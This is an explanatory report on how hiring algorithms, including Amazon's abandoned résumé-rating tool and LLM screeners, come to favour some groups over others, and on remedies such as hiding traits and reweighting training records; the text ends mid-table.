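# Hiring algorithms, skewed representation and the part HR expertise plays in testing them

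## What hiring algorithms do and what counts as discrimination

A hiring algorithm is software that finds, scores, ranks or rejects job applicants, using either rules learned from data or a language model. Employers build these tools or buy them from vendors, mostly to make hiring quicker and cheaper, though some also hope for better or more diverse recruits. The worry is that software built on past hiring will repeat its biases. Amazon, for instance, scrapped a résumé-rating tool after finding that it was biased against women.

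In a 2026 survey of more than 1,900 human resources (HR) professionals (House, 2026, *The Real Impact of AI in HR*), SHRM, the US professional association for HR staff, found that 27% of organisations use AI in recruiting. Some of these employers use it only to write job adverts or schedule interviews, so presumably fewer let software judge applicants. But the 27% is a share of employers, not of applicants, and SHRM found that 60% of organisations with at least 5,000 staff use AI. Each of these organisations handles far more applications than a smaller employer does.

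### One application, stage by stage

Hiring algorithms can affect people before they apply, because on many job sites software decides which users see which adverts. Engler noted in *We're using AI more and more for hiring* (2021) that this can steer adverts for science and technology jobs away from young women, and adverts for other jobs away from older people, without anyone intending it. People who never see an advert are not counted among the rejected applicants.

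Recruiters also search for people who have not applied, a stage they call sourcing. *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice* (Li, Lassiter and colleagues, 2021) describes how LinkedIn's recruiter tool turns a query, a job posting or the profile of an ideal candidate into a set of criteria and returns a ranked list. Other products suggest search terms. One newcomer among the 15 recruiters and HR professionals interviewed for the paper was surprised at how easy the job became once the software supplied the terms.

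After a candidate applies, a chatbot may check that she meets the minimum requirements, and résumé software compares her résumé with the job posting. If she passes this screening, the employer may ask her to take a written test, record a video answer or play a game. Software records how she plays the game and infers her reasoning ability or personality from it, although the game is only indirectly linked to the skills needed for a job such as payroll clerk.

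Employers can automate part of the interview too. Some ask candidates to record answers to fixed questions, and software then transcribes the speech and analyses the text. Two vendors, HireVue and TalView, had also analysed faces, which Engler thought went far beyond what AI could do. Software can also help set the salary in an offer. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five language models estimate a salary for each candidate in a simulated hiring process.

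Engler warns that small biases at separate stages can add up. If women pass each of four stages at 90% of the men's rate, no single stage looks alarming, but women pass all four at about 66% of the men's rate (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

### Where the score comes from

Many of these tools rely on supervised learning. A developer collects records of past applicants or employees. Each record holds features, such as years of experience or the words on a résumé, and a label, which is the outcome the model is trained to predict, such as "was hired" or "rated highly". The training procedure gives each feature a weight, then repeatedly compares the model's predictions with the labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. A new applicant's score is an estimate of how likely a person with those features was to receive that label.

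The score predicts the label, which may not match how well someone does the job. If managers gave women lower ratings for equal work, a model that predicts ratings accurately will score women lower. Engler makes this point about performance reviews and salaries, which partly reflect workplace bias. Checking the model's accuracy against the same reviews will not expose the problem, because the reviews themselves are biased.

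A hiring algorithm can still discriminate by sex after the column marked "sex" is deleted, because other features can act as proxies. A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected trait without being the trait itself, such as the name of a women's college. Training will put weight on a proxy whenever doing so improves the predictions.

An LLM screener, by contrast, is a large language model that an employer instructs to judge, score or compare applicants. It need not have been trained on the employer's own hires. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used a typical set-up. They told the model to act as an HR hiring manager, gave it a job posting and one candidate's profile, and asked whether the candidate should get a phone screen, allowing only "yes" or "no" as an answer. Any leanings the model has come from the text it was trained on and its developer's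 later adjustments to its behaviour, so an employer with a spotless hiring record can still end up with a skewed screener. There is also no file of company labels to inspect, so finding out how the screener treats applicants requires running applications through it.

### Different treatment and neutral rules

A protected group is a set of people who share a trait on which the law forbids discrimination. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin (Kline, Rose and Walters, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, 2022). The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Title VII also protects sexual orientation and gender identity. Guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces federal laws against job discrimination, also lists age (40 or older), disability and genetic information.

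An employer can break these rules in two ways. One is to treat a person differently because of the trait, which lawyers call disparate treatment. Kline and colleagues cite a 2019 EEOC case against a retail chain, in which the agency alleged that staff at two shops told a male applicant that the company did not consider men for sales jobs. The other is to apply a neutral rule that screens out a group. In the same year, the EEOC sued a trucking company over a physical abilities test given to everyone, alleging that it had a disparate impact on women.

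The second kind of case is based on selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass a given stage. If 40 of 100 women pass screening, their rate is 40%. Adverse impact means a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whatever the employer intended. The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. A low rate alone doesn't show whether the test measured something the job needs.

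Both kinds of discrimination occur in software. A screener that changes its answer when only the name on the application changes is treating people differently. A model that marks down gaps in employment applies one rule to everyone, but it may reject more women if more of them have taken time out for children. Swapping names will catch the first problem but miss the second, because the employment gap is the same under either name. Comparing selection rates can pick up both, but an employer can't tell from that comparison which of the two is present.

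### Four places to balance

People who ask for "balanced representation" may mean balance in the training data, the applicant pool, the shortlist or the hires. A group's share can differ widely between these. For example, an employer's tool might have learned from past hires, 10% of whom were women. The employer then receives 400 applications, 100 of them from women, shortlists ten women and ten men, and hires one woman and three men.

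| Where | Women's share |
|---|---|
| Training data | 10% |
| Applicant pool | 25% |
| Shortlist | 50% |
| Hires | 25% |

Only the shortlist is split evenly between women and men. The employer shortlisted 10% of the women and about 3% of the men, then hired 10% of the shortlisted women and 30% of the shortlisted men. Overall, women and men each had a 1% chance of being hired, even though their chances differed at each stage. A claim that a process is balanced means little unless the stage and the proportion are specified.

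### The human baseline

Hiring software takes over decisions from people who also discriminate, and the best evidence of human discrimination comes from name-swap tests. Researchers send employers otherwise identical applications under randomly assigned names that signal different groups, then count the replies. In ordinary employment statistics, a gap between groups might reflect things employers know about applicants that researchers don't, but assigning the names at random rules out that explanation.

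*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) describes an experiment that many later tests follow, including those on language models. The researchers took real résumés from job sites, removed names and contact details, and swapped schools and employers between Boston and Chicago to disguise the owners. They used birth records to choose first names that were much more common among either Black or white babies. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names that people didn't associate with the intended race. They answered most newspaper adverts with two stronger and two weaker résumés, putting a distinctively Black name on one résumé in each pair.

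In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with 4,870 résumés, those with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black-sounding names 6.45%. The white rate was 3.2 percentage points, or about 50%, higher, which means roughly ten applications per callback for white names and fifteen for Black names. A stronger résumé raised the white rate from 8.5% to 10.8%, but the Black rate only from 6.2% to 6.7%, a rise too small to distinguish from chance. When Bertrand and Mullainathan ranked résumés by a statistical prediction instead of their own sorting, Black applicants did benefit from higher quality, though still less than white applicants. They acknowledge that the experiment measured callbacks and not job offers or wages, that some employers may not have noticed the names, and that newspaper adverts are only one route to a job.

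Kline and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, starting in 2019. They sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, with up to 125 vacancies per company, each in a different county. A vacancy normally received four pairs of applications, with one white and one Black name in each pair. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 points, or 9% of the Black rate. The proportional gap is much smaller than in 2004, largely because employers replied to far more applicants overall. Kline and colleagues also suggest that very large firms may discriminate less.

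Later papers cite different figures for this result. Keita and colleagues give 2.1 points, while Gao and colleagues give 1.6 and describe it as the gap left after adjusting for employer and occupation. The original supports 2.1 as the average. The 1.6 probably comes from a regression in the original that estimates the effect of each résumé feature separately for white and Black names. There, 1.6 is the gap for one reference applicant, a man under 40 with no associate degree and no clubs or pronouns on his résumé. The racial gap was wider among women, which helps explain why the figure for a male applicant is lower. Adjusting for employer and occupation should change the gap little, since both applications in a pair went to the same vacancy. When Kline and colleagues separated company effects from job-title effects, the mean gap was 1.96 points.

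Discrimination also varied by company. Men and women did equally well overall, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women, and the gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies. On race, the worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. A test of a hiring tool can therefore find no gap across all jobs even when the tool favours men in some jobs and women in others.

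Software may have made some of the decisions in this baseline. The employers of 2001 and 2002 mostly received their résumés by fax, but 83 of the 108 companies in the later study used an outside hiring platform, and vendors of such platforms often advertise automated screening. Kline and colleagues doubt that the platforms explain the differences between firms. They put the platforms' share of the variation in racial gaps at 0.1%, but that calculation has a misplaced decimal point, and their own estimates imply about 10%, which is still a small part.

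The pattern holds beyond these two experiments. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 field studies in 30 countries, which found racial and ethnic discrimination widespread and little changed over time. It would therefore be unfair to compare a hiring algorithm with a process free of bias. One argument against hiring algorithms, though, is that applicants can try elsewhere when discrimination is concentrated in certain firms, which is harder if many employers use the same biased tool.

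### Who brings what knowledge

In the larger experiment, the strongest predictor of a small racial gap was centralised hiring, which Kline and colleagues measured by how few phone numbers a company used to call applicants back. They suggest that firms with more sophisticated HR practices may replace individual discretion with rules. The finding is a correlation, and counting phone numbers is a rough way to measure how centralised a company's hiring is.

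HR practitioners are the recruiters, HR managers and HR analysts who run or oversee hiring for an employer. According to Li and colleagues, recruiters write job descriptions, post adverts, look for candidates and read résumés, while HR managers support teams of generalists, specialists and analysts. HR practitioners know how their employer hires in practice, including which listed requirements managers routinely waive, where applicants come from, and which branch gives everyone very positive reviews.

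Industrial-organisational psychologists specialise in measuring what a job requires and testing whether a selection method predicts performance in it. A psychologist assessing a tool that scores payroll clerks would ask what the work consists of, whether higher scorers do it better, and whether the sample is large enough to tell. The two groups overlap, and some of the people Li and colleagues interviewed held graduate degrees in the field. But a recruiter can have twenty years' experience without ever testing a selection method this way, and a psychologist from outside the company may not know that its performance ratings are unreliable.

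## How Amazon's recruiting tool learned to prefer men

Almost everything publicly known about Amazon's recruiting tool comes from one October 2018 Reuters story, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018). Its sources were five people familiar with the project who spoke on condition of anonymity. Most later accounts retell that story, and some add details that are not in it.

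### What Amazon built

The project began in 2014 with a team at Amazon's engineering hub in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people. Amazon was about to hire on a huge scale, and its headcount more than tripled between June 2015 and the time of Dastin's story, to 575,700. According to Dastin, the team wanted software that could crawl the web for people worth recruiting, and the programs also reviewed applicants' résumés. They rated candidates from one to five stars, much like products on Amazon's shopping site. One source said everyone wanted an engine that would take in 100 résumés and return the five people to hire.

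The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught each one to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The models searched for patterns in résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, most of which came from men. The size of that majority is unknown because Amazon did not publish the gender split of its applicants or even of its technical workforce.

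Dastin doesn't explain how the models turned terms into star ratings. A common design would add up the weights of the terms in a résumé, and even a design this simple can produce the behaviour that the sources described.

### The words that counted

By 2015 Amazon had realised that its system was scoring men and women differently for software development and other technical work. Dastin's sources described several patterns in the scores.

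The models gave little weight to skills that were common among IT applicants, such as the ability to write various kinds of code. Ordinary training can produce this result, even in a tool for hiring programmers. Suppose 950 of 1,000 applicants list a programming language, and managers hire the same share of people with it as without it. Listing the language then doesn't help predict who gets hired, so training leaves its weight near zero, even if the skill is essential to the job.

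The models gave more weight to writing style, favouring candidates who described their work with verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Only one of the five sources gave this detail. The system also marked down any résumé containing the word "women's", as when an applicant had captained a women's chess club, and gave lower scores to graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name.

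Amazon's tool learned to prefer men without a column for the applicant's sex. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021) cites it as a case with no explicit gender input, only gendered information elsewhere in the résumé.

Amazon then edited the programs to make them neutral to these terms. The sources told Dastin that the models could still sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. Executives lost hope for the project, and Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

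### A pool of 1,000 applicants

An invented example shows how a model can learn such a penalty and why deleting a word may not remove it. Suppose 800 men and 200 equally qualified women apply to a company over several years. Managers hire 160 of the men (20%) and 20 of the women (10%). A developer then trains a model on all 1,000 résumés, with "was hired" as the label.

The word "women's" is on 60 of the women's résumés. Managers hired 10% of these women, the same rate as for women generally, so 6 of the 60 résumés are labelled "hired". Of the other 940 résumés, 174 (18.5%) have that label. Because the word identifies people whom managers were less likely to hire, giving it a negative weight reduces the model's errors, and training does so even though the women who wrote it were no worse at the job.

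Now the developer deletes "women's" from the list of terms and trains the model again. Suppose half the men and a fifth of the women used the verb "executed" on their résumés, and that using it has nothing to do with ability. Managers hired 80 of the 400 men who used it and 4 of the 40 women, so 19.1% of the résumés with the verb are labeled "hired", compared with 17.1% of the résumés without it. Training therefore gives "executed" a positive weight, which benefits men more often than women.

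Even a gap of two percentage points can matter a great deal in a ranking. If the verb is the only term with any weight, everyone who used it ranks above everyone who didn't. An employer that shortlists the top 440 people gets 400 men and 40 women, which is 50% of the men and 20% of the women, for an impact ratio of 0.4. The managers whose decisions the model learned from had an impact ratio of 0.5, so the tool's shortlist disadvantages women more than the managers' decisions did.

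A model can separate men's résumés from women's more accurately when it uses more words, and Amazon's models could use about 50,000 terms. Suppose that "captured" is also on half the men's résumés and a fifth of the women's, and that within each sex people use the two verbs independently. Both verbs then appear together on 200 men's résumés and 8 women's. Anyone with the top score is almost certainly a man, although neither verb is a reliable sign of sex by itself.

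In the last version, managers hire 20% of women and 20% of men. Nothing else changes, and men still outnumber women four to one.

| Managers' hiring | Term | Hired with the term | Hired without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of men, 10% of women | "women's" | 6 of 60 (10%) | 174 of 940 (18.5%) |
| 20% of men, 10% of women | "executed" | 84 of 440 (19.1%) | 96 of 560 (17.1%) |
| 20% of both | "women's" | 12 of 60 (20%) | 188 of 940 (20%) |
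| 20% of both | "executed" | 88 of 440 (20%) | 112 of 560 (20%) |

The penalty and the bonus both disappear, so in this example the model's preference for men came from the difference in hiring rates, not the shortage of women in the data. A real training procedure fits all the weights together instead of comparing one word at a time, but with the biased pool it would still produce the penalty and the bonus.

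### Deleting proxies

Both words in the example are proxies for sex. A developer can find "women's" by reading through the terms, but "executed" is much harder to spot because plenty of women use it and nothing about the word suggests gender. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper on auditing résumé screeners, names postal codes, universities and language use as possible proxies for race, gender or social background.

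Developers can go much further than Amazon's reported edit. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* describes increasingly thorough ways to remove gender from a résumé. A developer can take out names and email addresses, then words such as "salesman" and "waitress", then any feature that helps predict the applicant's gender. If the model represents words as lists of numbers, known as embeddings, the developer can also remove the part of those numbers that tracks gender. But some terms that predict gender may also predict ability, so the paper measures how much predictive performance a screener loses as gender becomes harder to detect.

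The law may not treat a proxy as a neutral rule either. European law separates direct from indirect discrimination, roughly as American law separates disparate treatment from disparate impact. Penalising traits closely associated with gender would usually count as indirect discrimination, but *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023), which discusses the Amazon tool, argues that it could be direct discrimination if the criterion is "inextricably linked" with sex. Attending a women's college seems a strong candidate for that description, unlike using a verb such as "executed".

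### When the label is wrong

In the invented pool, the label was wrong for some of the women. Suppose that a fifth of each group, 160 men and 40 women, deserved to be hired. Managers hired all the deserving men but only 20 of the deserving women, and the other 20 went into the data as rejections. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) formalizes this by giving each positive example from the disadvantaged group a probability ν of receiving a negative label. In this example, ν is 0.5. Adding more women's résumés labeled the same way would not help, because only 10% of them would still be marked "hired".

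A developer with only the data can't tell whether the labels are wrong. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* offers two explanations for a pattern like Amazon's. The data may mismeasure reality, as they do when managers reject good female candidates. Or the data may be accurate but reality itself biased, for example because women had been discouraged from technical careers and fewer suitable women applied. Either would produce the same 6 hires out of 60, and either way a model that learns from the data would mark down a well-prepared woman for belonging to a chess club.

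The model could also be accurate by the usual measures. According to the same paper, Amazon's algorithm was not necessarily less accurate for women than for men. In the invented pool, a model that predicts a 10% chance for each woman exactly matches how managers behaved.

Training a model to predict job performance instead of who was hired changes the problem and can even reverse the bias. Suppose managers score interviews out of ten and hire men who score at least 6 but require at least 8 from women. The women they hire will tend to do better at work than the men they hire with similar résumés. A model trained on performance without the interview scores may therefore rate résumés higher for containing the word "women's". *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) derives this result for a manager who holds African American applicants to a higher standard than white ones. The more biased the manager, the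 higher the algorithm's predictions for African Americans, and the more of them it would hire.

That reversal depends on how the managers were biased. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes a male manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires women only if they interview below average. The women he hires would probably perform worse than their résumés suggest, so a model trained on their performance would underrate the next woman with a similar résumé. A developer who sees only résumés and performance records cannot tell which kind of manager made the hires. The performance ratings may also be biased, as Engler's point about performance reviews implies.

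### When there are too few women

In the fair version of the pool, where managers hire 20% of everyone, the expected number of hires among the 60 women with "women's" on their résumés is 12. Chance could easily produce anything from 6 to 18. The model would penalise the word if there were 6 hires, because the data would look exactly as they did under the biased managers, and would reward it if there were 18.

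Chance errors are larger for rarer terms. If ten graduates of a particular women's college apply and each has a 20% chance of being hired, there is about an 11% chance that the company hires none of them. Amazon had 500 models. If each had been trained on ten such graduates, the training data for more than 50 models would have included no hires from the college, and the data for about 60 would have included at least four, at least double the true rate. Developers can reduce such errors by limiting the weight that training may give to rare terms, but this also limits what the model can learn about small groups. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* makes the general point that predictions are more accurate for the majority when the sample for another group is very small.

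Small samples produce errors in both directions, which helps distinguish them from biased labels. If nearly all of the 500 models had a penalty on "women's", it would be hard to attribute to chance. Dastin doesn't say how many models had the penalty, or how many résumés each one was trained on.

It also matters which women are missing, so the women's share of the data is a poor guide to the damage. If half of the 200 women in the fair pool are missing at random, managers will still have hired about 20% of those who remain. If the missing women are 20 of the 40 who were hired, the rate drops to 20 out of 180, or 11%, and the penalty returns. *Recovering from Biased Data* covers this case too, by allowing positive examples, negative examples or both to be under-represented.

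### When the score measures resemblance

A developer who has no records of rejected applicants, or chooses not to use them, can still build a tool that scores people by how closely their résumés resemble those of past hires or current staff. A male majority in that group is enough to skew the scores toward men, even if every past hiring decision was fair.

In the fair pool, managers hired 160 men and 40 women. Of these 200 people, 88 used "executed" (44%) and 12 had "women's" on their résumés (6%). A tool that compares applicants with this group will treat "executed" as fairly typical and "women's" as unusual, so it may mark down résumés that contain "women's". Including the rejected applicants would have shown that the word made no difference to who was hired, since 6% of all applicants had it too. A tool that leaves them out can reward traits that are common among employees even if those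 traits don't make someone a good employee.

In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, Goodman (2018) said that the software received data about the résumés of Amazon's existing engineers, who were overwhelmingly male. She argued that software that searches for similar résumés is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the make-up of the workforce. Her argument is sound for a tool of that kind, but she went too far in saying that all such hiring tools search for people who resemble a group designated as successful. The model in the biased pool instead compared people who were hired with people who were not.

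### What happened at Amazon

Published accounts disagree about what Amazon's models learned from. Fortune (2018) described a decade of résumés from Amazon job applicants, while Goodman referred to the résumés of Amazon's engineers. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* describes a tool that selected candidates based on ten years of hiring decisions. All three accounts draw on Dastin's Reuters story, which reported only that the models observed patterns in résumés submitted to Amazon. Dastin did not say whether the data recorded who was hired, or what label, if any, the team used.

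The sources said the tool gave little weight to common coding skills. This is slight evidence that it compared successful candidates with unsuccessful ones. If it had simply looked for people who resembled past IT applicants, one might expect those skills to count heavily, since nearly all of those applicants had them. But the evidence is inconclusive, because some methods of measuring resemblance between documents deliberately give less weight to common terms, which do little to distinguish one document from another.

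The familiar explanation, that the tool preferred men because most of the résumés came from men, is therefore incomplete. It is sufficient if the tool scored new résumés by their resemblance to past ones. If the tool compared hires with rejections, something else must also have gone wrong, such as managers favouring men or chance patterns in small samples. *Fairness Is Not Enough* blurs this distinction by giving women's under-representation in technical roles as an example of a pattern that AI will learn as a sign of success. More than one of these causes could have been present, and they could have differed across the 500 models.

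### Unqualified people with high scores

The tool had another problem that gets far less attention. Dastin's sources said it often recommended unqualified candidates for all kinds of jobs because of problems with the data behind the models' judgements. They said the tool returned results almost at random, and that Amazon shut the project down. The trade magazine Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018), which didn't name its source, similarly reported that Amazon dropped the project for many reasons, one being that it never returned strong candidates.

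A tool can be both biased and nearly random, because its scores can be random with respect to ability but still strongly related to sex. In the biased pool, a fifth of the men and a fifth of the women deserved to be hired, and deserving candidates were no more likely than others to use "executed". The 440 people who used the verb therefore include about 88 deserving candidates, or 20%, which is no better than a lottery among all 1,000 applicants. But the lottery would pick about 80% men, and the tool picks 91%.

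The low weight on coding skills suggests one way that unqualified people might have ranked highly. People who can't program seldom apply for programming jobs, so a model trained on applicants has few examples of people who lack the skill. That may do no harm when the model ranks similar applicants, but Amazon's team also wanted to search the web, where most people are not programmers. A marketing manager who "executed" three campaigns could then outrank an engineer who described her work more plainly. This explanation is a guess, because Dastin did not report what was wrong with the data.

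Removing the gender gap would not have been enough to make a tool like this useful for hiring. A lottery would pass a comparison of selection rates because it selects men and women at the same rate, but its selections are unrelated to ability to do the job. An employer would find this problem only by checking whether people with higher scores were better at the work, which is a test of the tool's validity.

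Bias against women does not fully explain why Amazon scrapped the tool. Amazon knew about the bias by 2015, edited the programs, and kept the team for some time afterwards. When explaining why the project ended, the sources mentioned lost hope and near-random results. Nobody has reported how much each factor mattered to the executives who made the decision, but Amazon might have spent longer repairing a tool that found excellent engineers.

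### Whether recruiters used it

Amazon has said little about the project. In the version of the Reuters story that Arab News published on 10 October 2018, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, the company declined to discuss the tool and said it was committed to workplace diversity and equality. An updated version of the story adds the denial that people now often quote, in which Amazon told Dastin that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates".

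The sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations when searching for new hires, but never relied solely on the rankings. Amazon did not dispute that recruiters looked at the recommendations. The two accounts may be compatible if Amazon meant that recruiters used the tool only to find people and assessed them by other means, or if it defined evaluation narrowly. Either way, a candidate whom the tool ranked low might have lost a chance that a recruiter would otherwise have given her.

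Later summaries have made Amazon's denial broader than its statement to Reuters. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* reports Amazon as saying that the algorithm was never used. Recruiter reported that the project stayed in a trial phase and that Amazon never rolled it out to a larger group, which is consistent with some recruiters having seen the results. It is not publicly known how many did, or whether anyone gained or lost a job as a result.

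Even less has been reported about the part HR staff played. Dastin credits Amazon's machine-learning specialists with uncovering the bias and mentions the HR department only because it was about to start a hiring spree. He doesn't say whether HR practitioners or industrial-organisational psychologists helped to choose the training data, set the requirements for each job or review the recommendations. Recruiters may well have complained about unqualified people near the top of a list, but no account says that they did. Nobody has reported whether people who understand hiring were involved, so the case can't be used as an example of engineers building a hiring tool without them.

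### Amazon's later tools

In the 2018 story, one of Dastin's sources said Amazon was still using a much weaker version of the old engine for chores such as removing duplicate candidate profiles. Another said a new team in Edinburgh was trying automated screening again, this time with a focus on diversity.

In 2022, the news site Recode reported some details of a later Amazon tool, Automated Applicant Evaluation, from a leaked internal paper. ERE (2022), a publication for recruiters, summarised the report. The tool tries to predict which applicants for certain corporate and warehouse jobs will succeed, and sends them to an interview without a recruiter's involvement. Like the earlier tool, it reportedly scores applicants by resemblance, but it uses a more selective comparison group, the résumés of high-performing employees.

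According to the internal paper, from 2021, the model's precision was comparable to that of the manual process, and the model was "not evidencing adverse impact". Precision normally means the share of selected people who succeed. If success meant getting through interviews with Amazon's managers, the result would mainly show that managers approved the model's picks about as often as they approved the recruiters' picks. The claim about adverse impact is more relevant to the old problem, but ERE gives no selection rates for it. A reader can't tell which groups Amazon compared, or whether it looked at each job separately.

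Amazon describes a similar arrangement in an undated account of its hiring technology. For some types of role, machine learning identifies applicants who can move forward before a recruiter reads their résumés, and recruiters review everyone else. This is safer than letting software reject people, but applicants who move forward early have an advantage if the jobs fill quickly. Amazon says it studies each new tool before launch to see whether people from different groups benefit similarly, and monitors outcomes by gender and race afterwards. It also says that successful candidates tend to be more diverse when it uses the screening tool. These are the right things to check, but the account gives no figures and does not define "diverse" or "similarly".

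Amazon now also sells hiring software to other employers. In April 2026, its cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), released a trial version of Amazon Connect Talent. According to AWS's *Amazon Connect Talent for AI-powered hiring (now available in Preview)* (2026), AI agents interview candidates by voice, give them assessments and score the results. Bensinger wrote for Reuters that the product was meant for large-scale hiring, such as shops taking on staff for the holidays. Amazon itself had hired about 250,000 seasonal workers the year before.

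The new product starts from a job description instead of old résumés. AWS's *Amazon Connect Talent FAQs* explains that the product's agents turn an employer's requirements into test questions and a structured interview, which recruiting managers can change before the interviews begin. Recruiters then see the scores, transcripts and reasoning, and decide whom to hire. Since everyone answers questions about the same skills, a word such as "executed" should matter less than it did in a résumé screener. However, AWS also says that Amazon's decades of hiring data and science inform the assessments, but doesn't explain what those data contribute or which outcome the scores are meant to predict.

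The product also hides candidates' names and other identifying details from recruiters. An AWS executive said in TechRepublic's *AWS Expands Amazon Connect Into AI Tools for Hiring* that this would promote objectivity by keeping the focus on skills. It may well reduce the kind of discrimination that name-swap tests find among recruiters. But the software interviews and scores candidates before recruiters see the results, and hiding a candidate's name can't correct a score that is too low. Goodman warned in 2018 that speech patterns can lead video-interview software to exclude people from particular ethnic or racial groups. Voice interviews could raise the same concern.

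### Learning from its own choices

Developers may update a hiring tool using records that include the people it selected. This problem does not arise when a tool is trained only once. There is no public evidence that Amazon's abandoned tool was updated this way. But the developer of a tool that sends applicants to interview has to decide what to do about the applicants it did not select.

*Hiring as Exploration* (2024) describes two ways to handle applicants who had no interview. The paper's own models leave them out and learn only from applicants who were interviewed, because nobody knows how the others would have done. As a model selects more applicants, their outcomes are added to its training data. The other approach, which the paper describes as common, is to count everyone who had no interview as a failure.

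To illustrate the difference, suppose 1,000 people like those in the invented pool apply the following year, and the company interviews only the 440 who used "executed". New managers have replaced the old ones. They treat men and women equally and hire 20% of the people they interview, or 80 men and 8 women.

If the developer counts everyone else as a failure, the hiring rate in the new data is 20% with the verb and zero without it. The gap has grown from two percentage points to 20. The company also hired 10% of all male applicants and 4% of all female applicants, so the tool will penalize other signs of being a woman too. This happened through no fault of the new managers, because the tool rejected 160 women based on the old managers' decisions and the developer then recorded those rejections as evidence about the women.

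Training only on people who had an interview avoids that mistake. Among the 440, managers hired 20% of the men and 20% of the women, so the new data contain no difference in hiring rates between them for the model to learn. But all 440 used "executed", so the new data don't show how applicants without the verb would have done. If the developer adds these results to the old records, the old gap in favour of the verb will remain, and the tool may keep excluding the same kinds of people.

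*Hiring as Exploration* acknowledges another limit of its measures. Even for people who were interviewed, the outcome is whether a manager made an offer or a hire, and managers may be biased. A model that predicts those outcomes well gives the company more of the applicants its managers already prefer. To find out whether the 560 applicants without "executed" could do the job, the company would have to interview some of them despite their low scores, then track how those it hired performed.

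## What balancing the data or the shortlist can repair

An employer whose hiring tool favours men can hide applicants' sex from the tool, rebalance the data it learns from, reorder its ranking, or change the list that recruiters choose from. These remedies fix different faults, so an employer that picks the wrong one can balance the numbers without removing the bias.

### Hiding the trait

An employer can delete the column for sex and remove names and photographs, which stops a screener from reacting to a woman's name. But proxies remain, such as the verb "executed" in the invented pool of 800 men and 200 women. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) describe a similar problem at LinkedIn, where they worked, in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*. They found it easier to correct a finished ranking than to clean the training data, partly because other features carried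 the same information as the protected trait.

Hiding the trait can also make a tool harder to test, because comparing women's and men's selection rates requires knowing each candidate's gender. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, had to infer gender for more than a third of the CVs at a Danish job portal that hides names and gender from its recruiters.

Race is harder to infer. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) used software to sort candidates into four racial groups by name. The software agreed with human annotators only 65.5% of the time. The annotators were guessing too, from names and profile pictures, and agreed with each other 82% of the time. An employer can avoid the guesswork by asking applicants about protected traits, keeping the answers away from the tool and the recruiters, and using them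 only for testing. But many applicants may not answer. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members had told the company their race or ethnicity.

### Copying and reweighting records

If a tool for detecting skin cancer fails on dark skin, its developers can collect more pictures. But an employer with too few women in its records can't go back in time and hire a more diverse workforce, as the University of Maryland business school's publication Smith Brain Trust points out. Developers of hiring tools therefore adjust the records they have. Kamiran and Calders survey several ways to do this, including changing some labels, resampling the records, and weighting them differently.

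Suppose the developer in the invented example includes each woman's record four times in the data. There are now 800 records for men and 800 for women. Managers hired 20 of the 200 women, so 80 of the 800 women's records are marked "hired". The women's hiring rate is still 10%, against 20% for the men.

Equalizing the headcount strengthens one of the proxies, the verb "executed". Before the copying, 19.1% of people who used it were hired, compared with 17.1% of those who didn't. Afterwards the rates were 17.1% and 13.8%, so the gap grew from two percentage points to more than three. The verb became a better clue to sex because most of the records without it now belonged to women, and sex still predicted who got the job.

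Copying women's records does help with another problem: training usually minimises total errors, so a model can do badly on a small group without raising the total much. If men outnumber women four to one, using four copies of each woman's record makes errors about women count as much as errors about men. But the copies add no information. If ten graduates of a women's college applied and managers happened to hire none of them, the data would contain 40 rejections instead of ten, and the model may penalise the college more heavily.

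Reweighting deals with the gap in hiring rates. The developer gives every record a weight, and training treats a record with a weight of 2 as if it appeared twice. The weight depends on the person's group and outcome:

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

P(group) is the group's share of all records, P(outcome) is the share of records with that outcome, and P(group and outcome) is the share with both. Multiplying the first two gives the share expected to have both if group and outcome were unrelated, and dividing by the third compares that with the actual share. Women make up 0.2 of the pool, hires 0.18 and hired women 0.02, so a hired woman's record gets a weight of 0.2 × 0.18 / 0.02 = 1.8. A hired man's record gets 0.8 × 0.18 / 0.16 = 0.9. Two software toolkits for reducing bias, AIF360 and one from Holistic AI, include this method.

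| Group | Outcome | Records | Weight | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Hired | 20 | 1.8 | 36 |
| Women | Rejected | 180 | 0.911 | 164 |
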